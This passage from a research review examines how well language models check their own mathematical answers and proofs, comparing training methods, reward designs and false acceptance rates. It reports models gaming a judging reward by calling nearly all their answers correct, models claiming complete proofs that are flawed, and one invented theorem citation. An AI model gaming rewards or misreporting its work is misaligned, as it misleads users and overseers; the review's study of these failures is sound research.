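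A model's hidden states may therefore indicate its errors more accurately than its verdicts do, and Chen and colleagues found that training on verification can make the verdicts more accurate. The probes give less reason to expect improvement on errors that a model makes consistently, because its hidden states during those errors often resemble its hidden states for correct answers.

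## Whether learning to solve also teaches checking

Ordinary RLVR rewards a model for solving problems but not for correctly judging whether an answer is right. Practice at solving might still improve its judgment, since both tasks use the same arithmetic and facts. Several groups have tested this by training copies of one model in different ways and comparing how well the copies judge answers.

### Solving practice and judging practice

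Chen and colleagues started from three instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model only to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge its own answers, each for 1,000 steps with GRPO. For judging practice, the model first answered a batch of questions, and a program labeled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. They discarded questions that had only wrong answers, then picked equal numbers of right and wrong answers for the model to judge. Without that balance, the model could earn a high reward by always giving the more common verdict.

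Each model then judged solutions written by a different model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model | Correct verdicts before training | After solving practice | After judging practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% (+0.4) | 62.3% (+16.7) |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% (−4.6) | 65.7% (+5.9) |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% (+4.4) | 69.5% (+5.0) |

Chen and colleagues conclude that getting better at solving does not make a model better at verifying. Results from the two smaller models support this, but in the largest, with 7 billion parameters, practice at solving improved judging by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from practice at judging. With only three sizes tested, it is hard to tell whether larger models learn more about judging from solving or whether the largest model's result is a fluke.

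The table also shows how well the models judged another model's work. Lu and colleagues found that post-training improved judgment of unrelated models' answers much more than self-judgment, so these figures may make solving practice look more helpful for self-checking than it is. Chen and colleagues' training curves for the 1.5-billion-parameter model show that solving practice didn't improve its judgment of its own answers either.

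Judging practice also taught the models to solve. The next table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy after solving practice | Accuracy after judging practice | Tokens after solving practice | Tokens after judging practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

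The two copies differed more on some benchmarks than they did on average. At 7 billion parameters, the copy trained to judge did better than the copy trained to solve on MATH-500 (74.7% against 70.9%) but much worse on AIME 2025 (11.7% against 18.1%). Training to solve may also be a weak baseline. In a majority-vote test on MATH-500, it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score only from 52.2% to 54.2%, while training to judge raised it to 55.2%.

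Chen and colleagues think the traces became shorter because the models learned when a check was worth making. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to continue. The copy trained to judge recovered much more often than the untrained model, while training to solve problems helped only slightly. As in the earlier experiments with inserted errors, the models had not made these mistakes themselves.

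### Verdicts on a model's own answers after RLVR

In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm closely related to GRPO, to train Qwen2.5 base models to solve mathematics problems, then had the models rate their own solutions. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 74.5% of MATH-500 problems and correctly judged 75.9% of its answers. On AIME 2024, it solved 12.1% of problems and correctly judged 21.7% of its answers.

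On all five benchmarks, the model's verdicts were less than ten points more accurate than accepting every answer would have been. On AIME, it misjudged at least 75% of its wrong answers, even if all its correct verdicts were on wrong answers.

In one trace from a model trained this way, the check missed an error because it used the same incomplete rule as the solution. The problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The model proposed 222 because it is divisible by 2 and 3. It then wrote "Let's verify", repeated both tests, and confirmed the answer. But a multiple of 30 must also be divisible by 5, so the right answer is 2,220.

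Other measurements support the same conclusion, though each is limited. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) gave Qwen3-8B further RLVR until its accuracy stopped rising. They then ran the resulting model in a loop of judging and revising, with either that model or the original Qwen3-8B as the judge. The new model was only a slightly better judge. The original had already been through reasoning training, so this result measures only the effect of the additional RLVR.

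Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of RLVR on GSM8K. They trained probes to detect reasoning mistakes they had planted in problems. The probes' AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, so the internal signal of an error did not get clearer. But accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so the model learned little that the probes could have detected.

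### Learning from a better-informed copy

A label of "correct" or "incorrect" does not show where a plausible solution goes wrong. Wu and Raghunathan found a way to supply that information without human graders. A model that misses an error in its own solution can often find it when shown a reference solution, because it then only has to compare the two. Their method, self-trained verification, uses the model with the reference as a teacher and trains the same model to imitate the teacher without seeing the reference.

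Let *x* be a problem, *y* the solver's attempt and *y*\* the reference solution. The verifier in training is *V*<sub>θ</sub>, and *V*\* is the teacher. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(V_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y)\,\|\,V^\star(\cdot \mid x, y, y^\star)\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence *D* between the two models' probabilities for what to write about the attempt, including the verdict and the criticism. The second term rewards verdicts that match the answer key, and λ sets its weight.

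During training, the verifier writes its own feedback and learns how the teacher would have continued from there. Wu and Raghunathan also tried fine-tuning the verifier on the teacher's own feedback, which did not help. They suggest that a verifier trained this way starts making errors as soon as its wording departs from the teacher's. Rewarding correct verdicts without a teacher helped only slightly.

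They tested the verifier on problems that Qwen3-8B rarely or never solved. The "hardest" group contains problems it failed in all 32 attempts, and the "hard" group those it solved less than 20% of the time. In each run, the solver wrote an answer, the verifier judged and criticised it, and the solver revised until the verifier accepted or a limit was reached (20 rounds in the mathematics tests). These are the results on SciKnowEval, a set of questions in chemistry, biology, physics and materials science:

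| System | Hardest | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no checking | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained self-checking | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained verifier | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, no checking | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, no checking | 8.0% | 23.6% |

The comparison with larger models is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose problems that were hard for Qwen3-8B and gave the larger models no revision rounds. The comparison with untrained self-checking is fairer, since both used the same solver and the same loop. The gains were smaller in mathematics. Accuracy with the trained verifier reached 5.5% on the hardest problems, up to twice the figure for untrained self-checking. On the hard problems, it reached 27.4%, compared with 20.6% for untrained self-checking.

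In one of the mathematics problems, a sequence starts 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 2,020, and each term after that is the average of the previous 2,020 terms. The task is to find the sequence's limit, rounded down. The solver took the plain average of the first 2,020 terms and answered 1,010. The right answer is 1,347, because the later terms among the first 2,020 are included in more of the averages that follow. The untrained verifier accepted 1,010. The trained verifier rejected it and identified the plain average as the mistake, but did not explain how to find the limit.

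Both the verdicts and the criticism improved. When the two verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the correct share of those accepted was about three to five times higher for the trained verifier. To measure the effect of criticism alone, Wu and Raghunathan took the verdicts from the answer key and changed only the feedback. On the hard problems, criticism from the untrained model raised final accuracy by 5.2 points compared with only saying that the solution appeared to be wrong, and criticism from the trained verifier added another 3.2. GPT-4's criticism had made almost no difference in graph colouring, so the value of criticism evidently depends on the model and the task.

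### Feedback during the solver's own training

In a second experiment, Wu and Raghunathan used the verifier to train the solver. They kept the verifier fixed and started with the Qwen3-8B model that ordinary RLVR could no longer improve. In each training episode, the model attempted a problem, received the trained verifier's feedback and revised its solution. The reward depended on whether the final revision matched the answer key.

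This training improved the solver's first attempts even with no verifier present, so the solver had not merely learned to rely on feedback. Accuracy rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest, relative gains of 30% and 37%. Continuing ordinary RLVR for the same number of steps brought no gain.

The solver also improved when it gave itself feedback, with no trained verifier and no reference solutions.

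| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLVR | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| With the solver's own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| With the trained verifier's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |

These figures average the two groups of problems. In the last column, each solver used the kind of feedback it had trained with, and the RLVR solver checked itself. The solver's own feedback produced 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on first attempts, even though untrained self-checking is poor. That suggests much of the benefit came from practice at revising, regardless of how good the criticism was. A run in which the solver revised after an uninformative message would help settle this, but the experiment did not include one.

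Revision could help in training because GRPO provides no training signal on a problem the model never solves, and a revised attempt sometimes succeeds when all the first attempts fail. Kang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned models on traces full of rechecking. The fine-tuning mostly improved the models' first answers.

Ordinary RLVR also left the solver poor at using feedback. Revising in response to feedback worked better for the original Qwen3-8B than drawing the same number of fresh answers and letting the verifier choose, but the reverse was true after RLVR. Wu and Raghunathan attribute this to training that rewarded only the first attempt.

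### Rewarding solving and judging together

Most methods for teaching self-verification train the model to solve problems and check its solutions in the same run. In *Trust, But Verify*, the model solves a batch of problems, then rates a sample of its own solutions and earns a reward for each rating that agrees with the marking program. In *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), the model gives its verdict in a second turn of the conversation. In *FABSVer*, by Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), the model writes its solution and verdict in a single response, which cut training time to 51% to 71% of that needed by Liu and colleagues' method.

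| Method | Reward for judging | Accuracy with one answer, solving only → both |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 1 for a rating that matches the marking program | 41.7% → 42.9% (7 billion, five benchmarks) |
| Zhang and colleagues | More for spotting the rarer kind of answer | 81.4% → 83.6% (7 billion, MATH-500); 37.7% → 43.0% (1.5 billion, AIME 2024) |
| Pan and colleagues | Part of a combined reward for answer and verdict | 41.7% → 44.1% (7 billion, five benchmarks) |

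Pan and colleagues took their results for solving-only training from Liu and colleagues instead of rerunning it, so other differences between the two set-ups may explain part of their gain. Chen and colleagues compared several training schedules under the same conditions. Mixing solving and judging in every step changed average accuracy by +0.9, 0.0 and −1.7 points at the three model sizes. Alternating between periods of each raised it by 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points.

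The details of the reward matter because a model can get a high reward by always giving the same verdict. In *FABSVer*, a right answer gets a reward of 1 with a correct verdict and 0.5 with a mistaken one, while a wrong answer gets 0.25 with a correct verdict and 0 with a mistaken one. If the model thinks its answer has probability *q* of being right, the expected reward is *q* for accepting it and 0.5*q* + 0.25(1 − *q*) for rejecting it. Accepting has the higher expected reward whenever *q* is above one third, so the reward favours accepting some answers that the model thinks are more likely wrong than right.

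Pan and colleagues found that early in training, the models exploited the reward for judging by calling nearly all of their own answers correct. That reward rose only because the answers were improving. The models began to tell correct answers from incorrect ones later, once their accuracy at solving problems levelled off.

Zhang and colleagues weighted their reward so that always accepting answers and always rejecting them earn the same on average. If six of eight answers to a problem are right, for example, accepting a right one earns 0.5 and rejecting a wrong one earns 1.5. However, GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, and all the verdicts on one answer have the same weight, so the division should cancel most of the weighting's effect. Their 7-billion-parameter model still judged answers better with the weighted reward than with a plain reward of 0 or 1.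 The weighting made less difference in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### Whether false acceptance fell

None of these three papers reports a false acceptance rate, but we can bound it using their other figures. For Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, we can calculate it from the accuracy of the model's verdicts (87.2%) and their F1 score, which combines precision with the share of right answers accepted. Even after training to judge, the model accepted 60 of its 82 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of about 73%, along with 414 of its 418 right ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judging the same answers, accepted 49 of the 82 wrong ones, or 60%. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter model's verdicts were correct 56.7% of the time, while rejecting every answer would have scored about 57%.

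The main gains in the other two papers need a similar comparison. Liu and colleagues report that training on both tasks raised their 1.5-billion-parameter model's judging accuracy from 26.8% to 74.5%. But that model solved only 24.4% of the problems, so a verifier that rejected every answer could have scored as much as 75.6%. The next table makes the comparison for the 7-billion-parameter *FABSVer* model.

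| Benchmark | Right answers | Correct verdicts | Best score from a fixed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.4% | 88.3% | 77.4% (accept all) |
| AMC 2023 | 53.1% | 76.9% | 53.1% (accept all) |
| OlympiadBench | 41.0% | 70.1% | 59.0% (reject all) |
| Minerva | 35.4% | 47.5% | 64.6% (reject all) |
| AIME 2024 | 13.8% | 85.8% | 86.2% (reject all) |

The model clearly learned to distinguish right answers from wrong ones on MATH-500, AMC and OlympiadBench. On AIME, it accepted at most about 16% of its wrong answers, while the solving-only model misjudged at least 75% of its own, but it may have done this by rejecting almost every answer. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, it accepted at least 26% of its wrong answers. Its verdicts there could still improve accuracy if it accepted a larger share of its right answers than of its wrong ones.

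Better verdicts gave modest gains when the models used them to choose among several answers. Zhang and colleagues weighted a vote among 16 answers by the model's own verdicts, and the weighted vote beat a plain majority vote in nine of ten comparisons. The largest gain was 5.7 points, for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024. However, writing the verdicts took about a quarter to a third as many tokens as solving the problems, and a plain vote could have used those tokens to generate more answers. Liu and colleagues gained 0.2 and 1.9 points by weighting a vote among four answers.

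A model can also learn to state how likely its answer is to be right instead of giving a yes or no. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe models trained with RLVR as systematically overconfident. The researchers train the model's confidence alongside its answers, and report better calibration in mathematics and code, as well as better decisions about when to abstain. *RL-ARC* (2026) notes that earlier methods of this kind still tended to assign high confidence to wrong answers on benchmarks unlike the training data.

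### Training on answers the model has approved

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, removed the answer key from the training signal altogether. They gave post-trained Qwen3 models questions in mathematics, science and programming without any answers. The model wrote eight solutions to each question and then checked them in three stages:

1. It guessed the question from the solution alone and compared its guess with the real question.
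2. It looked for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
3. It judged whether the solution was complete and correct.

The model repeated each stage five times, and a solution passed only if every verdict was favourable. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the first passing solution to each question, but did not train it to judge solutions.

For Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 69.3% on AIME 2026 and from 39.3% to 46.0% on problems from HMMT, a math tournament run by Harvard and MIT students. The mean gain was 8.4 points, though the paper's abstract gives 16.7, which is the sum of the two gains. Mean gains were 5.6 points in science and 4.2 in programming.

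In mathematics and science, some of this improvement would have happened without checking. Training on unfiltered solutions raised the mean by about 2.4 points in mathematics and 3.3 in science, but lowered it by 1.6 in programming. Lee and Liang tried nine combinations of sample size and filter strictness. All nine beat unfiltered training in programming and eight did in mathematics, but only four did in science. The model's verdicts therefore contained useful information about its own programs and mathematics, but the evidence for science is weak.

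The form of the check also affected the gain. When the model simply judged whether each solution was correct, again five times each, the mean gain in mathematics was 4.9 points instead of 8.4. Lee and Liang did not measure how many wrong solutions passed either version of the check.

Lee and Liang also ran the procedure only once, whereas the gain from self-filtering that Song and colleagues measured almost disappeared over repeated rounds. Although the training used no labels, Lee and Liang chose which saved version of each model to keep by its accuracy on benchmarks with known answers.

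### The answer key behind the verifier

Every other method here depends on an answer key during training. Chen, Liu, Zhang, Pan and their colleagues use it to label the answers that the model learns to judge. Wu and Raghunathan use it to reward verdicts and also show the teacher a reference solution. Even when their solver learned from its own feedback, the key determined the reward. These methods still rely on an external checker, but during training instead of during use, much as Kambhampati's account of compiled verifiers describes.

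An answer key can supply labels only for questions that have a final answer. It also marks a right answer as correct when the reasoning behind it is faulty, so a model trained on those labels learns to predict agreement with the key and may learn to overlook faulty reasoning. This is why DeepSeekMath-V2, which judges written proofs, needed human grading for part of its training.

The models trained in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the training and testing was in mathematics. Wu and Raghunathan's results in science and Lee and Liang's in programming suggest that the methods can work in other subjects, but both groups evaluated them on tasks with answers that a program could grade. None of the researchers trained a verifier in one subject and measured its false acceptance rate in another.

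A trained verifier may also need retraining when its solver changes. Liu and colleagues compared a model that judged its own latest answers throughout training with one that learned from stored answers by a finished solver. The two models ended up about equally good at solving problems, but the one trained on stored answers was much worse at judging its own work. A developer who keeps improving a solver would therefore probably have to keep labelling its new mistakes.

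## Checking mathematical proofs written in ordinary language

A model trained with an answer key can earn full reward for a faulty argument, which makes proofs a hard test for it. Suppose a problem asks for the largest product of two non-negative numbers that add up to 10, and a model writes this proof:

> Call the numbers *x* and *y*. Swapping them changes nothing in the problem, so the product must be largest when they are equal. Then *x* = *y* = 5, and the largest product is 25.

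The answer is right, but the second sentence of the proof is wrong, because symmetry does not force the maximum to occur where the numbers are equal. The sum of the squares, *x*² + *y*², is just as symmetric, yet it is smallest when both numbers are 5 (50) and largest when they are 10 and 0 (100). A valid proof rewrites the product as

$$x(10 - x) = 25 - (x-5)^2$$

which cannot exceed 25 because a square is never negative.

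Many theorems, such as the statement that there are infinitely many primes, have no final answer to check against an answer key.

Models often reach the right answer with an invalid proof. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 5,000 proofs by six models, graded by 13 judges with experience of top mathematics competitions. On one set of 112 problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 found the right answer about equally often, but requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and 109 of those came from o3.

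### Training a model to look for flaws

DeepSeek tried to train a model that could judge proofs as well as write them. According to Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, models trained on final answers often call a proof valid even when it contains obvious logical flaws. Their method has four parts:

1. **A verifier.** The team collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to list a proof's flaws and then score it. If the experts gave a score of *s* and the verifier gave *s*′, its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.
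2. **A check on the reported flaws.** With that reward alone, the verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws. Mathematicians therefore scored the verifier's reports too, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores.
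3. **A prover.** Starting from the verifier's weights, the team trained a model to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. When they asked this prover to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore began to reward the assessment as well.
4. **New labels.** As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find. The team ran the verifier many times on each new proof and kept a reported flaw only if most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed it. The results became new training labels. In the last two rounds this process replaced human graders entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

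If the prover follows the required format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the score the prover gives itself, and *m* is the meta-verifier's rating of the prover's written assessment. With *m* = 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Prover claims 1 | Prover claims 0.5 | Prover claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
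| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

A correct proof always receives a higher reward than a flawed one, and an accurate assessment receives a higher reward than an inaccurate one. If a proof can only be fully correct or fatally flawed, the prover maximises its expected reward by giving the verdict it thinks more likely. The *FABSVer* reward, by contrast, favoured accepting any answer with more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

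The weakness is that the verifier, rather than a mathematician, assigns *s*. The verifier and the prover start from the same weights. If both miss a flaw in a proof, the prover gets full reward for the proof and for its confidence in it.

### What experts graded and what the verifier graded

For each of the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and assessed each proof 64 times, for a total of 4,096 assessments per problem before any revision. It then revised the best proofs in response to the reported flaws, stopping after 16 rounds or once a proof passed all 64 assessments. Mathematicians graded the highest-scoring proof for each problem.

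| Test | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024, for North American undergraduates | Experts | 118 of 120 points; best human score 90 |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Experts | Ahead of Google DeepMind's Deep Think (IMO Gold) on the basic half |
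| 91 in-house problems | Its own verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category |
| IMO 2024 shortlist, 31 problems | Its own verifier | Scores rose with up to seven revisions |

The expert grades are strong evidence that the method produces correct proofs. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini on the 91 in-house problems is much weaker evidence, because DeepSeek had trained its own model to satisfy the verifier that graded the proofs.

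The shortlist test has the same problem, although it bears more directly on self-checking. The model revised each proof until it gave itself a perfect score or ran out of attempts. The verifier gave well above average scores to the proofs the model rated highest. This shows that the model had learned to predict the verifier's scores, but a mathematician might have scored the proofs differently.

The contests provide a small independent test. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs of fully solved problems passed all 64 assessments, and that the model typically identified the real flaws in its other proofs. But only four problems across the three contests were not fully solved, which is far too few to estimate a false acceptance rate. A user with less computing power also could not run 64 assessments of every proof.

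### How often models accept flawed proofs

Larger sets of graded proofs better show how well ordinary models judge proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues tested judges on 292 proofs, 36% of them correct, so a judge that rejected everything would have been right 64% of the time. GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning training, was right 61.4% of the time. Among reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 was right 80.9% of the time and GPT-5 89.3%. Two human judges who graded the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time. GPT-5 accepted at most about 17% of the flawed proofs, the rate if all its mistakes were of this kind.

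GRPO training that rewarded an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model for matching human judges' verdicts also raised its score from 70.7% to 83.8%. The training and test proofs came from the same collection, so the improvement may be smaller on other proofs.

Giving the judges an official solution made little difference. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 0.3 points and o3's rose by 2.8. In Wu and Raghunathan's experiments, a reference solution helped a model find errors in its own work, but those problems had final answers to compare, whereas a correct proof may take a completely different route from the official one.

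*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, April 2026) tested two leading models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four smaller open models on olympiad proofs that experts had graded. Balanced accuracy, which is 100% minus the average of the false acceptance and false rejection rates, ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When asked to judge the same proof three times, the smaller models were up to 25% less likely than the leading models to give the same verdict each time.

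Almost all of the difference in accuracy came from accepting flawed proofs (which the paper calls false negatives). The small models' false acceptance rate was 13.3 points higher on average, while their false rejection rate was 1.1 points higher. In the two typical mistakes Naik and colleagues found, the judge either repeated the flawed reasoning and accepted it, or supplied an argument to fill a gap in the proof and then accepted the proof as if the argument had been there.

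The researchers used the second habit to design a better prompt, which told the judge to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was not trivial. With this and 11 other specialised prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found 137 of 140 known errors, counting an error as found if any prompt exposed it. But judges using the specialised prompts also rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. To balance missed errors against wrongly rejected proofs, the researchers accepted a proof only if at least 8 of 12 judgments were favourable. On one dataset, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%.

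So the small models could find many errors that they missed when asked only for a verdict. Among the leading models, a prompt that demanded a strict step-by-step check reduced false acceptances almost to zero for most models, but it also led them to reject many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%.

Models do worse when they must award points. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) tested 20 models, mainly on 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The researchers took correct solutions and planted errors that should lower the score by a particular number of points out of seven. They measured agreement with a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Two experts reached 0.76. Every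 model stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them.

The study reports how much models over-grade on average, rather than a false acceptance rate. When given the reference solution and marking scheme, Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.2 points too many, Qwen3.5-27B 1.7 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.7 too few. The models improved when they first wrote an argument for each possible grade and then judged which was fairest. Kimi's average excess fell to 0.2 points, and Gemini's agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63.

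All the USAMO solutions began as correct proofs, so most of each solution was sound, which may have encouraged generous grades. The solutions also covered only six problems, so a model that misunderstood one problem could misgrade several solutions.

### Models grading their own proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues tested how well models grade their own proofs by having four models each judge all four models' proofs. Naik and colleagues and Ospanov and colleagues did not test this, and Ospanov and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.6 out of their evaluation because they had used it to generate some of the flawed proofs. The last two columns below are simple averages of Dekoninck and colleagues' figures.

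| Model | Accuracy on its own proofs | Accuracy on the other three models' proofs | Other three models' accuracy on its proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.4% | 86.4% | 84.3% |
| o4-mini | 81.3% | 84.7% | 84.6% |
| o3 | 76.9% | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 84.4% | 80.3% | 84.2% |

Three of the four models judged their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs. Their proofs do not seem to have been unusually hard to judge, since the other models did about equally well on all four sets (last column). This supports Lu and colleagues' finding that capable solvers are worse at checking their own work. However, the 292 test proofs came from six models, an average of about 49 each, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The figures also combine false acceptances with false rejections.

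Other evidence is mixed. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), o3 judged 81% of its own proofs correctly and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, while Gemini did about equally well on its own proofs (91%) and o3's (89%). The paper found no compelling evidence of bias. *QEDBENCH* (2026) tested whether judges gave higher scores to university-level proofs from their own model family, and found almost no effect after controlling for proof quality and the judge's strictness. But a judge without favouritism can still miss errors that both it and the solver tend to make.

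Even an imperfect judge can improve a model's results. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs of each problem and choose one. A single proof was correct 26% of the time. Choosing by verdicts or scores on individual proofs raised this to 36%, and choosing by a tournament of paired comparisons raised it to 47%. So o4-mini's comparisons often identified the better of two proofs, even though its separate verdicts were less useful. However, a tournament selects a proof even when none of them is correct.

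### Rejecting a proof if any check finds a flaw

A single flaw can invalidate a proof, so one check that finds a real flaw should outweigh any number of checks that find nothing. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore rejects a proof if any one of several checks reports an error. In the best version, the model first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. It stops as soon as it finds an error, so it uses little computation on proofs with obvious flaws.

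These are the results for GPT-5-mini on 1,000 olympiad proofs. The false acceptance rate for the single check follows from the paper's other figures.

| Method | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| One check of the whole proof | about 34% | 8.3% |
| Up to seven checks, of the whole and then its parts | 18.4% | 15.0% |

The seven checks unanimously accepted 18% of flawed proofs and 85% of correct ones. If they had made errors independently at the rates in the first row, those figures would have been about 0.05% and 55%. The checks therefore often agreed, and the model accepted some flawed proofs every time. This is also why a majority vote made almost no difference in the same paper.

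Some apparent false rejections were correct, and the human graders were wrong. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that the graders had marked correct and GPT-5-mini had rejected. The model had found a critical error that the graders had missed in 10 of them and a minor error in 6, and its objection was nonsense in the other 4. For the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. Pessimistic verification depends on most objections being valid, so it suits strong models better.

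The researchers then used the method in a loop in which Gemini 3 Pro wrote, checked and revised its own proofs of the six IMO 2025 problems, and they graded the final proofs by hand. Gemini scored 13 of 42 points without checking, 17 when it checked the whole proof 12 times, and 22 when it checked the whole proof and then its parts. The last method used nearly eight times as many tokens as writing a single proof, and the study did not test whether spending the same number of tokens on fresh proofs would have done as well. Self-checking raised the total score, but only one of the six final proofs earned full marks, and the score on the fifth problem fell from 6 to 4.

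### Research problems without published solutions

Contest problems have official solutions and a familiar style. In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released ten questions they had solved in their own research but not yet published. The best public models of the time, given one attempt at each question, struggled with many of them.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and judged at least five of the proofs likely to be correct, according to *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). The company had first thought the proof for the second problem was probably correct too, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Its process had included some expert feedback and exchanges between the model and ChatGPT to verify proofs, so people as well as models can accept a wrong proof of a research problem.

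*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) studies how proofs written in ordinary language go wrong. Its first question concerns a random field, which assigns random values across a three-dimensional space, and asks whether shifting the field by a smooth function leaves the same events impossible. The correct answer is no, but Gemini 2.5 Flash answered yes in all three attempts. In one attempt, it claimed that the field's distribution is equivalent to a simpler distribution and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The claim is false in three dimensions, though the rest of the argument follows from it correctly.

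All eight proofs in the study depended on an unproved claim of this kind, and none had a confirmed invented citation. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built a tool that searches for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and uses a language model to judge whether the claim needs a proof. It found the problem in four of the eight proofs but missed cases where a proof applied a real theorem in a situation the theorem does not cover. Eight proofs from a small model are weak evidence of how often stronger models make such errors, but they show that checking a proof's references is not enough.

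A checker can also reject a valid research proof because the proof relies on an unstated convention of its field. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), an AI checker failed in three runs to validate a correct proof of the seventh question. The proof assumed that certain groups can be written as groups of matrices, which specialists accept in that context although it is not true in general. When the researchers stated the assumption and supplied a sketch of the reference solution, the checker raised two more objections, then reconsidered and concluded that a different formulation it had found online did not invalidate the proof.

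*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a formal test, held in June 2026, of four AI systems on ten new problems. About 30 mathematicians refereed the 39 resulting solutions without knowing which system had written them, and at least two referees reported on each solution. They passed 17, judged that 3 needed major revisions, and rejected 19.

According to the published summaries, the model stated in 5 of the 22 failed solutions that its proof was incomplete, though in one it then carried on as if the proof were complete. Most of the others contained no such warning. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempt at the fourth problem quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem.

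The fifth problem, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, shows how differently systems built on the same model can behave. Three of the four systems used GPT-5.5 Pro:

- ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own claimed a complete proof. It had cited a result as true everywhere when the result holds only "almost everywhere", meaning with exceptions of probability zero. The referees thought that a non-expert would find this error hard to spot.
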